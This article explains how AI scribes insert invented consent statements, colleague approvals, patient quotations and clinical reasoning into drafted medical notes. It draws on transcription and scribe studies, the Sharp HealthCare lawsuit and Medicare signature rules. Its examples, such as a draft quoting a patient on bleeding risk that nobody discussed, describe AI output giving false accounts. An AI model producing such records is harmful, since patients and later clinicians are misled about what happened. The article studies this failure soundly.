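# Preventing AI-drafted clinical notes from inventing consent, approvals, quotations and reasoning

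## What a clinical note is for and how AI drafts one

A clinical note is the entry that a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, makes in a patient's record after seeing the patient. It usually covers what the patient reported, what the examination and tests showed, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next. Most notes are now kept in an electronic health record (EHR), which also holds the patient's orders, results and consent forms. Clinicians used to type their notes, dictate them or have an assistant take them down. Many now use an AI scribe, software that records the visit and drafts a note from the recording for the clinician to correct and sign. Hospitals and vendors also call this ambient documentation, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) calls it ambient voice technology.

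AI drafts sometimes state that a patient agreed to an operation, that a colleague approved a plan, that the patient said certain words or that the clinician considered a diagnosis and ruled it out, when nothing in the visit or the record supports it. Such content is called fabrication, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. People disagree about how to keep fabrications out of the record. Some would rely on the clinician's signature. Others would check each draft against the recording or label machine-written text, and a stricter group would bar AI from writing about consent and approvals.

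### Who relies on a note

A clinical note is primarily for clinicians who need to know about the visit later, such as the doctor on the night shift, the specialist who receives a referral, or the author six months later with no memory of the visit. The US federal rule on hospital records, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires the record to contain enough information to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress.

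Patients also read their notes through online portals. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, the legal scholars Gerke and Simon (2025) urge health systems to show patients their AI-drafted notes there and explain their right to correct mistakes, without making them feel responsible for catching errors.

Insurers base payment on the note. CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, says in its *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020), "If it is not documented, it has not been done." CGS Medicare (2024), a contractor that handles Medicare claims, tells doctors that their documentation should support the level of service they bill and warns them not to add material merely to reach a particular billing code. The note's wording can also affect how much insurers pay. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services*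 (2026) lists the clinician's assessment and plan among the documentation that can support an extra payment for a complex visit.

Courts and medical boards usually read the note only after something has gone wrong. The federal rule lets hospitals release original records under court orders and subpoenas. Boards license doctors and investigate complaints about them. In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that regulators and professional bodies require clear, contemporaneous records. By the time a case is heard, memories have faded and the note may be the only remaining account made at the time.

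None of these readers was in the room, but they take a sentence in the note as a report from someone who was, because a named person has signed it. The federal rule, as worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), requires "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service" to authenticate every entry. To authenticate an entry is to sign it and so adopt it as part of the record. A signature never guaranteed a first-hand report, because clinicians copied old notes forward and used stock phrases long before AI. O´Kane and colleagues trace part of the "note bloat" in electronic records to copying and pasting. Still, the signer had usually chosen the words, or at least chosen to paste them, whereas a clinician using an AI scribe first sees many of the words on the screen.

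### Four kinds of attributed statement

An attributed statement is a sentence in a record that says what a particular person said, did, agreed to, approved or reasoned. It is harder to check later than a measurement. The laboratory keeps its own copy of a potassium result, and a nurse can take a blood pressure again, but nobody can rerun a conversation. Four kinds of attributed statement matter most here: consent, approvals, quotations and reasoning.

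Statements of consent are the most familiar, such as "Risks, benefits and alternatives discussed; patient wishes to proceed." North Dakota Courts' *Federal definitions of designated medical records* reproduces the federal rule, which lists "properly executed informed consent forms" among the contents of a hospital record, but only for the procedures and treatments that the medical staff or the law specify. There may be no form for a new tablet or a joint injection in clinic, so the sentence in the note may be the only record of the patient's agreement.

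A statement of approval reports another professional's agreement, as in "Discussed with cardiology, who agree with stopping the anticoagulant." That colleague was probably not at the recorded visit and may never read the note. The same federal list includes the results of all consultative evaluations, so a formal consultation should have its own entry. A phone call or corridor conversation often has none, so a real approval given that way is hard to tell from an invented one.

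Quotations from patients must be more exact than summaries. If a note reads *Patient states, "I would never act on it"*, the next psychiatrist will take those to be the patient's exact words. A paraphrase presented as a quotation is false even if it fairly conveys what the patient meant. Exact words can matter a great deal when a clinician is assessing suicide risk, when abuse is suspected and when a patient refuses care.

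Clinical reasoning is the hardest of the four for anyone but the clinician to check. "Pulmonary embolism considered; imaging deferred given low probability" describes a thought the clinician may never have spoken aloud. Later doctors use such sentences to decide whether a question is still open. Insurers also care about them, because billing codes for office visits in the United States depend partly on the level of medical decision making.

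### Consent to treatment and consent to recording

A visit with an AI scribe can involve two separate agreements, and the note may mention both within a few lines. Consent to treatment is a patient's agreement to care after learning its nature, risks and alternatives. Gerke and Simon quote the American Medical Association's ethics code, which describes informed consent as a process of communication between patient and physician that ends in the patient's agreement to a specific medical intervention. Consent to recording is agreement that the software may capture and process the visit, and it does not cover a biopsy or any other treatment.

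The customs around recording are looser. At OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that uses the scribe built into the Epic record system, the cardiologist asks whether the patient is "ok for the computer to listen in" and then taps a phone to start (Meijer and de Jong, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, 2026). Since the question comes before the tap, the recording does not contain the patient's answer. In England, clinicians do not need explicit consent when the scribe supports a patient's own care. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that they must instead tell patients at the start of each interaction, give them a chance to object, and not use the tool if they do.

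*Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners (GPs), found that of the 141 who used AI scribes, 63% routinely sought patients' consent. O´Kane and colleagues cite research in which 81.6% of patients agreed after a brief explanation, against 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. A line such as "patient consented to AI documentation" may therefore appear in a note after a real discussion, a passing remark or no conversation about consent at all.

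Both kinds of consent have that gap between the act and its record. The patient consents in conversation, and a signed form, a ticked box or a sentence in the note is evidence of it. A patient can agree after a careful talk that nobody writes down, or sign a form without anyone explaining the risks. Gerke and Simon's central example is a hypothetical patient who declines recording on the consent form. An assistant then says that "most patients consent", and the doctor mentions relying on the tool. The patient gives in, and then does not ask the questions about drug use that prompted the refusal. A note of that visit could truthfully state that the patient consented to recording, but a later reader would not learn how the patient came to agree.

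### From the microphone to the signed note

The process starts with an audio recording. Some products use dedicated microphones and others a smartphone, and someone may have to start the recording by hand. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether the software cleans the sound, for instance by filtering noise or cutting out long silences and interruptions. The microphone picks up whatever people say near it while it is on, but not a nod, a form signed at the front desk or the call to a colleague after the patient has left.

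Speech recognition software then converts the sound into a written transcript. Many products also divide the transcript by speaker (diarisation). When a note attributes a statement to someone, the speaker labels matter as much as the words, because "yes, let's do that" is consent if the patient said it but not if her husband did. In its guidance, NHS England tells buyers to check whether users can see the transcript and correct a wrong label.

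Next, a large language model drafts the note. This is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. O'Kane and colleagues contrast transcription, which aims to reproduce faithfully what people said, with drafting, which requires judgement about what is clinically relevant, how to arrange it and what to leave out. Some products copy text from the transcript ("extractive" summaries), and others combine information into new sentences ("abstractive" summaries). Even an accurate abstractive draft consists largely of sentences that nobody spoke.

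Meijer and de Jong explain that in Epic the model can draw on the patient's chart as well as the transcript, so that a spoken "diuretic" becomes the documented prescription of furosemide 20 mg once daily. They regard this as the product's main advantage, since much of what matters in cardiology is in the chart and never comes up in conversation. Anyone checking the draft may therefore find sentences that the chart supports but the recording does not. The draft appears 15 to 60 seconds after the recording ends, sometimes with suggested orders.

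Template text may also enter the note at this stage. This is fixed wording that the record system or a clinician's own shortcut inserts without a language model, such as a normal examination or "all questions answered, patient agrees with plan". The word "template" alone often means something else, a set of headings and instructions that shape the model's summary and that users can sometimes customise. Unless the system marks the source of each line, a reader who finds a false statement of consent cannot tell from the wording alone whether the scribe wrote it or a clinician's shortcut inserted it.

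The clinician then reviews and edits the draft. Integrated products put it directly in the EHR; with many others, the clinician has to copy and paste it. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. Meijer and de Jong, who like the technology, admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. They found this unsafe with AI drafts and now believe that every line needs to be read.

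Once a clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the record, and the recording and transcript behind it are often deleted soon afterwards. The Amsterdam set-up keeps Epic's audio for a week. Digital Health reports that NHS England advises organisations to typically delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has verified the summary, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool's performance. There are good privacy reasons for this, but anyone who questions the note two months later may have only the note itself and people's memories to go on.

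Signed notes become source material for other documents. The same recording can also yield a referral letter, a plain-language summary for the patient and a set of clinical codes. Other AI tools work from the chart. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a 2025 national survey of 2,203 US hospitals, in which 45% used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, 34% to generate discharge summaries and 30% to generate prior authorizations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. A scribe with access to the chart can also use earlier notes and letters to draft the next note. If a clinician misses a false sentence when signing one note, it can therefore reappear in a later one, with the earlier note as its apparent source.

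### How widely clinicians use scribes

In the same hospital survey, ambient documentation was the most common use of AI, at 73% of hospitals. A hospital counts toward that figure whether a handful of its doctors use a scribe or nearly all do. Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported in January and February that they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, though that category is broader than scribes. Doximity, an online network for US doctors, asked its members specifically about voice-based documentation tools and found that use rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% the following winter, but its sample does not represent all physicians. Among the 1,003 British GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% used a scribe in August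 2025 and another 39% intended to start soon. All of these surveys closed by early February 2026, so current use is probably higher.

England has a national registry of companies that supply AI notetaking tools. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced it on 16 January with 19 companies, and Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026) counted 23 by 28 April. Under the terms of NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), suppliers "self-declare compliance" with NHS standards and submit a file that includes proof of registration as a medical device, evidence of benefit in the NHS, short demonstration videos and their own account of the model's accuracy and bias. Officials give feedback on the videos, but NHS England's guidance states that it carries out only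 "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the suppliers. A place on the registry is therefore no evidence that anyone independent has compared a product's drafts with what patients and clinicians said, and each NHS body has to make its own checks before it buys.

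## How invented consent, approvals, quotations and reasoning enter a note

Suppose a clinician telephones a patient about starting a blood thinner. (The visit is invented for illustration.) Nobody mentions that an AI scribe is recording the call. The clinician suggests apixaban, a common blood thinner, without giving a reason or talking about bleeding, and adds, "I'll check with cardiology tomorrow." When the clinician asks whether to go ahead, the patient says, "I suppose so." The draft that appears a minute later includes these statements:

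1. "Patient was advised of and consented to recording."
2. "Cardiology was consulted and agreed."
3. "Patient stated, 'I understand the bleeding risk and want to proceed.'"
4. "Apixaban was chosen because of fall risk."

Nothing in the call supports any of them, but all four would look normal in a signed note. They probably have different causes, so fixing one cause would leave the others in place. Some fabrications start in the speech recognition software and others in the language model that drafts the note. The consent sentence may be template text that someone at the health system wrote months before the call.

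### Words from silence and noise

The best-known research on invented speech concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short clips from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed the clips in April 2023 and again in May, then checked the differences by hand. For about 1.4% of the clips, Whisper's transcript contained words that nobody had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, for instance because they contained violence or made-up names, relationships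 and illnesses.

Transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when clips had longer stretches without speech. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Clinical visits also have many pauses, such as when the clinician listens to a chest or types, or when the patient works out how to answer. By 2024, Whisper was already in medical use. Entrepreneur relayed a report that it had transcribed seven million medical conversations through Nabla, which sells an AI scribe.

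Koenecke and colleagues believed at the time that the problem was specific to OpenAI. They ran the 187 clips for which Whisper had invented text through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable inventions. Whisper had improved by December 2023, when 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Neither result is a good guide to the present. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested a later version, whisper-large-v3, on 42 clips of room tone with no speech, and it output words for 61.9% of them. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, reports that three newer recognisers from other developers (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings. These figures are far higher than 1.4% partly because the clips contained no speech, so any output counted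 as an error.

According to Zolkepli, the part of Whisper that produces text is itself a language model, with sound as its input. When the sound carries little information, the model relies mostly on what text usually looks like and produces a fluent sentence. Many developers use a separate detector to remove stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. Zolkepli reduced the room-tone figure to 2.4% by retraining the model, but retraining can go too far. One version that other developers had trained on non-speech audio output words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the model it was built from. A scribe with that fault might invent less but miss a patient's quiet "no". Vendors combine these measures in different ways, so Whisper's raw failure rate is not the rate for any commercial scribe.

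In the blood-thinner call, a pause before "I suppose so" could have produced some extra words, but probably not the sentence about bleeding risk. Zolkepli found that these inventions come from a small set of stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". A sentence that fits the clinical context this well more likely came from the language model that drafts the note.

### Sections that the visit left empty

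Clinical notes follow a conventional order, so a model that predicts text has a strong pattern to follow under each heading. Even if nothing from the visit belongs under "Examination", the text that most typically follows that heading is a description of an examination.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the clearest examples in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each suspected error against the transcript. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of a sample of 21 surviving errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded what the patient described as physical examination findings. During one of those calls, the clinician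 said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft still had an examination section describing the rash.

The same thing happens with single facts. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record. A scribe connected to the EHR would not have had to guess a name, but it would still have no source for a conversation about risk that never took place. The researchers conclude that the products filled gaps with invented details, though they did not count how often a product flagged a gap instead.

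One example from Fox and colleagues comes close to invented consent. A clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the draft recorded that the patient had received that advice in the current consultation. Notes about starting a drug usually include a statement that someone discussed the risks, so a model is likely to add one whether or not anyone did. The example is still only indirect evidence of invented consent. Fox and colleagues sorted most of the errors they found into 17 groups, and none of the groups consists of invented consent, approvals by colleagues or quotations.

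### Plans that become completed acts

During a visit, people talk about what they will do, but notes mostly record what has already happened. In note shorthand, "discuss with cardiology" and "discussed with cardiology" differ by two letters. A model that condenses speech into this style can easily record a planned action as a completed one.

Fox and colleagues found such errors in drafts from all three scribes. In one consultation the patient still had to arrange an ECG with reception, but the draft recorded that the clinic had done it that day. Elsewhere a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the draft listed both as issued prescriptions. Another clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". Two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received, one of them with the words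 "Thumb spica applied". A draft can therefore be wrong about a treatment even when the clinician did mention it, though all the splint errors come from that one consultation and give little evidence of how common this is.

Whether a draft has overstated a plan is often debatable. The AI reviewers upheld only 4.5% of the suspected cases in which a plan or possibility appeared as done or definite, compared with 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements. Fox and colleagues point out that a dose is either right or wrong, whereas a reviewer has to judge how firm a statement the conversation justified. They had also told the reviewers to reject any suspected error they could defensibly reject, which partly explains the low figure.

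The cardiology sentence in the invented call is easier to judge because it makes two separate changes: it changes the tense of "I'll check" to "was consulted", and it adds "and agreed". No cardiologist was on the line, and nobody predicted what one would say. The model probably added the agreement because notes that mention a consultation normally give its result. If the clinician talks to a cardiologist who approves, then signs the draft the following evening, the sentence will be roughly true by then. It was still an invention when the scribe produced it, and the clinician may not notice because they remember the real conversation.

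### Wrong speakers and made-up quotations

Other errors start with the speaker labels in the transcript. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* that a speaker error can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding, or the reverse. The risk grows when a third person is in the room, and in India relatives routinely speak on the patient's behalf. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, adds that a clinician's question can be recorded as a fact the patient reported, and that the note may read so naturally that the error is hard to spot.

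Speaker labelling is still far from solved. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested commercial transcription services on recordings of groups, using a score that counts both wrong words and words assigned to the wrong person. Error rates ran from about 34% to 55% on clean audio and from 44% to 89% on the hardest recordings. A telephone call between two people is much easier to transcribe and label, so these figures show the risk in crowded rooms more than they estimate error rates in clinics.

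Clinicians who use scribes describe the same problem. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study, some reported drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Others had seen a draft include a discussion of chemotherapy orders after a nurse came into the room to ask about someone else. Fox and colleagues give a smaller-scale example, in which a grandmother's cancer was attributed to the patient's mother.

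When a patient speaks through an interpreter, the software may transcribe the interpreter accurately and still misreport what the patient said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. For the 10 errors in which the interpreter misrendered the patient rather than the clinician, the figures were 8 and 10. Any quotation from such a visit is at best the interpreter's wording, but a reader of the note would take it for the patient's.

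Quotation marks make these errors worse because they make invented words look like direct evidence. A language model predicts quotation marks as it does any other characters, and nothing in the prediction itself forces the words between them to match the transcript, so a developer has to add a separate check. In the blood-thinner call, a labelling error would explain the false quotation only if the clinician had mentioned the bleeding risk, and nobody did. More likely, the model replaced "I suppose so" with the sort of thing patients say in notes about blood thinners and put it in quotation marks, so the record shows a hesitant patient as an informed one.

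### Reasons that fit the diagnosis or the bill

When a clinician gives no reason aloud for a decision about a drug, the assessment section of the note still needs one, and a model can supply a reason that usually goes with that drug. Notes about blood thinners often mention falls, because a person taking one can bleed badly after a fall, so "because of fall risk" would fit many patients. If the scribe can read the chart, it may even have found a real fall there, but it would still have invented the claim that the fall was the clinician's reason.

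Staff in an outpatient trial of a scribe noticed this tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which reports the trial, quotes a hospital doctor who said that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Scribes can also make the opposite error and omit reasoning that the clinician voiced. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested repeatedly left out spoken diagnoses. In one case, the clinician told the patient about suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice that followed from it.

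An invented fact is more dangerous when it comes with an explanation. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells patient Rebecca Green's account to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Green had agreed to AI documentation at her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. It said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green says she has never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a reference to illegal drugs would damage her case.

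The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not find out how the mention of mushrooms got into it. Her best guess was an error in dictation or transcription. That guess is too uncertain to support the headline's claim that the scribe was at fault. If the error began with a misheard word, something or someone then linked the false drug use to a real symptom, which made the letter read like considered medical opinion.

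Billing could create a similar pressure, since a fuller account of the clinician's reasoning can support a higher payment. When the scribe company Abridge (2025) announced its contract with Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, it wrote that health systems are "compensated for the care they document they deliver" and promised "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation". A vendor or hospital might reasonably instruct a model to give a rationale for every decision, but if the clinician gave none during a visit, that instruction could lead the model to invent one.

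This route is plausible, but there is no documented case of it. Scribes can properly raise payments by recording work that clinicians did but used to leave out of their notes. To show that the fall-risk sentence was added for billing, an investigator would need the instructions the vendor or hospital gave the model. The sentence by itself fits the simpler explanation that falls and blood thinners often appear together.

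### Template text that appears whatever happened

A health system could produce the recording-consent sentence in the invented call without a language model. If it wants proof of consent, it can add a fixed line to every note that clinicians make with the scribe. The line appears whether the clinician asked the patient, forgot, or assumed that the front desk had asked. If most clinicians ask, the line will be true for most patients, and clinicians may stop noticing it for that reason.

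Fixed text will appear word for word in other patients' notes from the same clinic, whereas a sentence the model invented usually will not. If somebody has instructed the model to state that the patient consented, the wording may vary from note to note, but the cause is still a decision made before the visit. Nobody on the blood-thinner call mentioned recording, so the transcript gave the model no reason to raise the subject. A template or a standing instruction best explains the consent statement in that note.

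### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo, a patient, says he found such a sentence in his record. His lawyer filed a proposed class action, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. The details below are his allegations as the press has reported them.

Saucedo had a routine physical at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025, about three months after Sharp announced that it would use Abridge. According to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, he alleges that a clinician's device recorded the visit and sent the audio to the vendor's cloud, and that nobody told him about the recording or asked him to agree to it. His notes, which he later read in the patient portal, stated that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". He says both statements are false.

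Saucedo then contacted Sharp. According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording, De Marco writes in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, a report for the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS. Saucedo asked for the recording to be deleted. Medscape Medical News reports that staff told him they could not delete it promptly because the vendor kept such data for 30 days, and that they offered to remove or change the AI-generated note instead. Keeping the audio might not have settled the dispute over consent, because clinicians may ask for consent before the recording starts.

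The reports disagree about where the sentence came from. De Marco writes that, according to the lawsuit, Abridge's software inserted the false statements automatically. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* also says the AI apparently added them, but that article draws on the KPBS report, so it is not independent support. Medscape Medical News quotes the complaint, in which Saucedo's lawyer alleges that the defendants, Sharp and its affiliated medical groups, knew they had no reliable process for obtaining consent but "used boilerplate language" anyway.

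The quotation from the complaint deserves more weight than a reporter's paraphrase, and it suggests the sentence came from a template. The two accounts could both be right, since software can insert boilerplate automatically. Neither establishes that a language model composed the sentence after processing the visit, so people who cite the case as an example of AI "hallucinating" consent go beyond the reported facts. If the lawyer's description is accurate, a more truthful language model would not have changed Saucedo's chart.

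Abridge tells clinicians to ask patients for consent to recording. *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sisson's report for the *San Diego Union-Tribune*, quotes a sample script on the company's support pages that explains the recording and ends, "Is that okay with you?" Whether Saucedo's clinician said anything like this is disputed.

Saucedo wants compensatory and punitive damages, and his complaint cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, which is based on a copy of the complaint, reports that he also wants his medical records corrected and Sharp to use the technology only with proper consent. The proposed class could be large because the lawsuit, according to De Marco, estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp told reporters that patient safety and privacy are its top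 priorities and declined to discuss the litigation. Abridge did not respond to questions from Medscape Medical News or Sisson. The published coverage mentions no ruling, settlement or decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action, so the current status is unclear and the allegations are unproven.

A later Californian case, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, is easy to confuse with this one because it also involves Abridge. Three patients filed it in federal court on 8 April 2026 against Sutter Health and two organisations in the MemorialCare system. Potter Handy LLP's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the defendants recorded confidential visits and sent them to outside systems without clear notice or informed consent. It also alleges that the health systems adopted the tool partly to improve "the capture of billable medical services". The patients mainly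 object to the recording and disclosure of their conversations, whereas Saucedo also says that his chart contains a false account of his agreement.

Hughes reported the lawsuit's filing in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, and no outcome has been reported since. Similar suits have followed elsewhere, including a new one in Pittsburgh that O’Brien described in November 2026 in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*. It alleges that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

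## The case for relying on the clinician's signature

The four false sentences in the blood-thinner draft become part of the record only when the clinician signs it. People who would rely on the signature argue that it is enough, because whoever signs a note adopts every sentence in it and so has a duty to correct the draft. The signer also has good reason to correct it, since a defective note can cost the practice its payment and a false one can bring legal penalties. On this view, it does not matter whether a sentence came from misheard speech, a language model or a template, because the signer is responsible for it.

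Many of the institutions involved hold some version of this position. UTHealth Houston's compliance staff write in *Trust, But Verify!* that "responsibility remains with the provider and organization". The American Medical Association (AMA) calls accountability and physician oversight essential wherever doctors use AI in patient care. Vendors agree. Ensora Health, a record-software company, advises therapists in *Stay compliant* to review and sign every AI-assisted note themselves. Aduvera gives buyers of its AI scribe the same advice in *Navigating CMS Scribe Documentation Guidelines*. Vendors have an interest in making customers responsible for the product's mistakes, but that does not make the rule wrong.

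Supporters of relying on the clinician's signature can point out that anyone who later doubts a sentence in a note knows whom to ask. If the vendor, a hospital reviewer and the clinician shared the job of checking, each might assume that another had done it. The approach also needs no new technology, so a two-doctor practice with a phone app can use it as easily as a large hospital. Clinicians are used to it because they have long signed letters that typists prepared from dictation and notes that human scribes typed during the visit.

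Health systems may add that there is little to correct. Kaiser Permanente offers an AI scribe to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists. Good Morning America quotes Daniel Yang, a vice president at Kaiser Permanente, as calling hallucinations "quite rare". If he is right, reviewers mostly need to catch an occasional slip. But a clinician who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts may not read the next one closely.

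### Medicare's rules on signatures, scribes and AI

Medicare uses private contractors to check the notes behind the claims it pays, and CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) contains their instructions. Reviewers look for a signature either to confirm that a specific requirement in law or coverage policy has been met or to settle doubts about whether a document is genuine. They ignore a missing signature if no rule requires one and they do not need it to identify the author.

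The use of human scribes raised the question of who must sign a clinical note. CMS answered it in an instruction that RACmonitor, a news site on Medicare audits, dates to 5 May 2017. *CMS to MACs, CERT, SMRCs & ZPICs* (Kyles, 2017) quotes the central line, which forbids reviewers to deny a claim because a scribe has not signed or dated the note. The 2024 manual keeps the rule and explains that the treating clinician's signature "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided". CMS's fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) adds that clinicians need not record who transcribed an entry.

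CMS revised that fact sheet in July 2025, and its *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the additions. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, a physician or other practitioner must sign records transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software, to authenticate them. Ensora Health describes the change in much the same way. Neither reports any further step, such as comparing the draft with the recording. In effect, CMS now treats AI as it already treated human scribes.

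Reading the rule to cover only speech turned into text makes little sense, even though "transcribed" is an odd word for software that composes sentences nobody spoke. If a faithful typist's work needs the doctor's signature, a drafting program's work needs it at least as much.

The fact sheet is guidance, not regulation, and ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* criticises it for citing almost no legal authority. CMS nonetheless seems committed to the approach. HCC Buddy reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed a new activity for which clinicians could earn credit in a Medicare quality programme, and gave "AI-generated notes with clinician review" as one example.

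### The stricter rule for hospitals

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must also meet a federal condition on medical records. That condition, in eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), contains the authentication rule and requires every entry to be legible, complete, dated and timed. In *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009), CMS tells its hospital inspectors that a hospital needs an authentication method that makes each author take "a specific action" to verify that the entry is theirs or their responsibility, and that it is accurate.

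Under the guidelines, a doctor also cannot authenticate an entry that is not yet available to read, for instance because nobody has transcribed it. Nor can a hospital treat a note as approved because the doctor failed to reject it within a set number of days. The signature needs its own date and time, and the hospital must show how it prevents changes after signing. CMS wrote these requirements with dictation in mind, but they fit AI scribes well. A system that automatically filed drafts after 48 hours would break the rule against approval by default, however accurate the drafts were.

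CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revises many parts of the agency's hospital guidance, but its list of changes does not include the section on authentication. However, according to the government's web page for the document, such guidance generally lacks the force of law. The condition also binds hospitals, not independent doctors' offices, and the payment manual states that conditions of participation "are not conditions of payment". The clearest federal requirement that a signer verify accuracy is therefore a matter for hospital inspectors, not for the reviewers who decide whether Medicare pays.

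### What an attestation adds

If a note lacks a required signature, the clinician can often correct this with an attestation, a separate signed statement about the entry. CMS accepts an attestation only if it identifies the patient and the author of the entry has signed and dated it. A colleague in the same practice cannot sign instead. An attestation cannot replace a note that does not exist or backdate a signature that the law required before treatment began. When a reviewer asks for an attestation, the practice usually has 20 calendar days to send it.

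CMS offers optional wording for the clinician's declaration, which PDAC, a Medicare contractor, was still giving to suppliers in July 2026. The clinician declares that the entry accurately reflects "signatures/notations that I made" while treating the patient and that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge". The clinician also acknowledges that falsification can bring administrative, civil or criminal liability. The phrase "notations that I made" fits an AI-drafted note awkwardly, because the clinician did not make most of the notations in the ordinary sense. The declaration that the information is true, accurate and complete is much stronger than the usual claim that a note "adequately documents" care.

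But reviewers ask for attestations when a signature is missing or illegible, or when something about the document looks wrong. If a note is clearly signed and an invented sentence in it reads like the rest, they have no reason to ask for one.

### What a signature proves

An electronic signature is good evidence that someone using a particular clinician's login signed an entry at a particular time. Readers usually also take it to mean that the clinician read each sentence, compared it with what happened and found it true.

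The official wording allows both readings. The payment manual refers to adequate documentation, and the hospital guidelines refer to accuracy. The Mississippi Optometric Association's *Medicare Signature And Medical Record Authentication* (2023) goes further, stating that an optometrist's signature attests that they corroborate whatever staff have entered. None of these documents explains how to check the content, and all of them apply the signature to a whole record or entry, so a note with sixty sentences gets one signature.

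Enforcement focuses on what reviewers can see. CGS Medicare's *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025) explains that a signature is meant to show that the practice has documented its services accurately and fully, but the errors it reports are missing, illegible or undated signatures. The blood-thinner note contains all four inventions, yet with a legible, dated signature it would have none of these errors. The rule establishes who is responsible for a false sentence once somebody has found it, but it prevents one only if the signer reads carefully.

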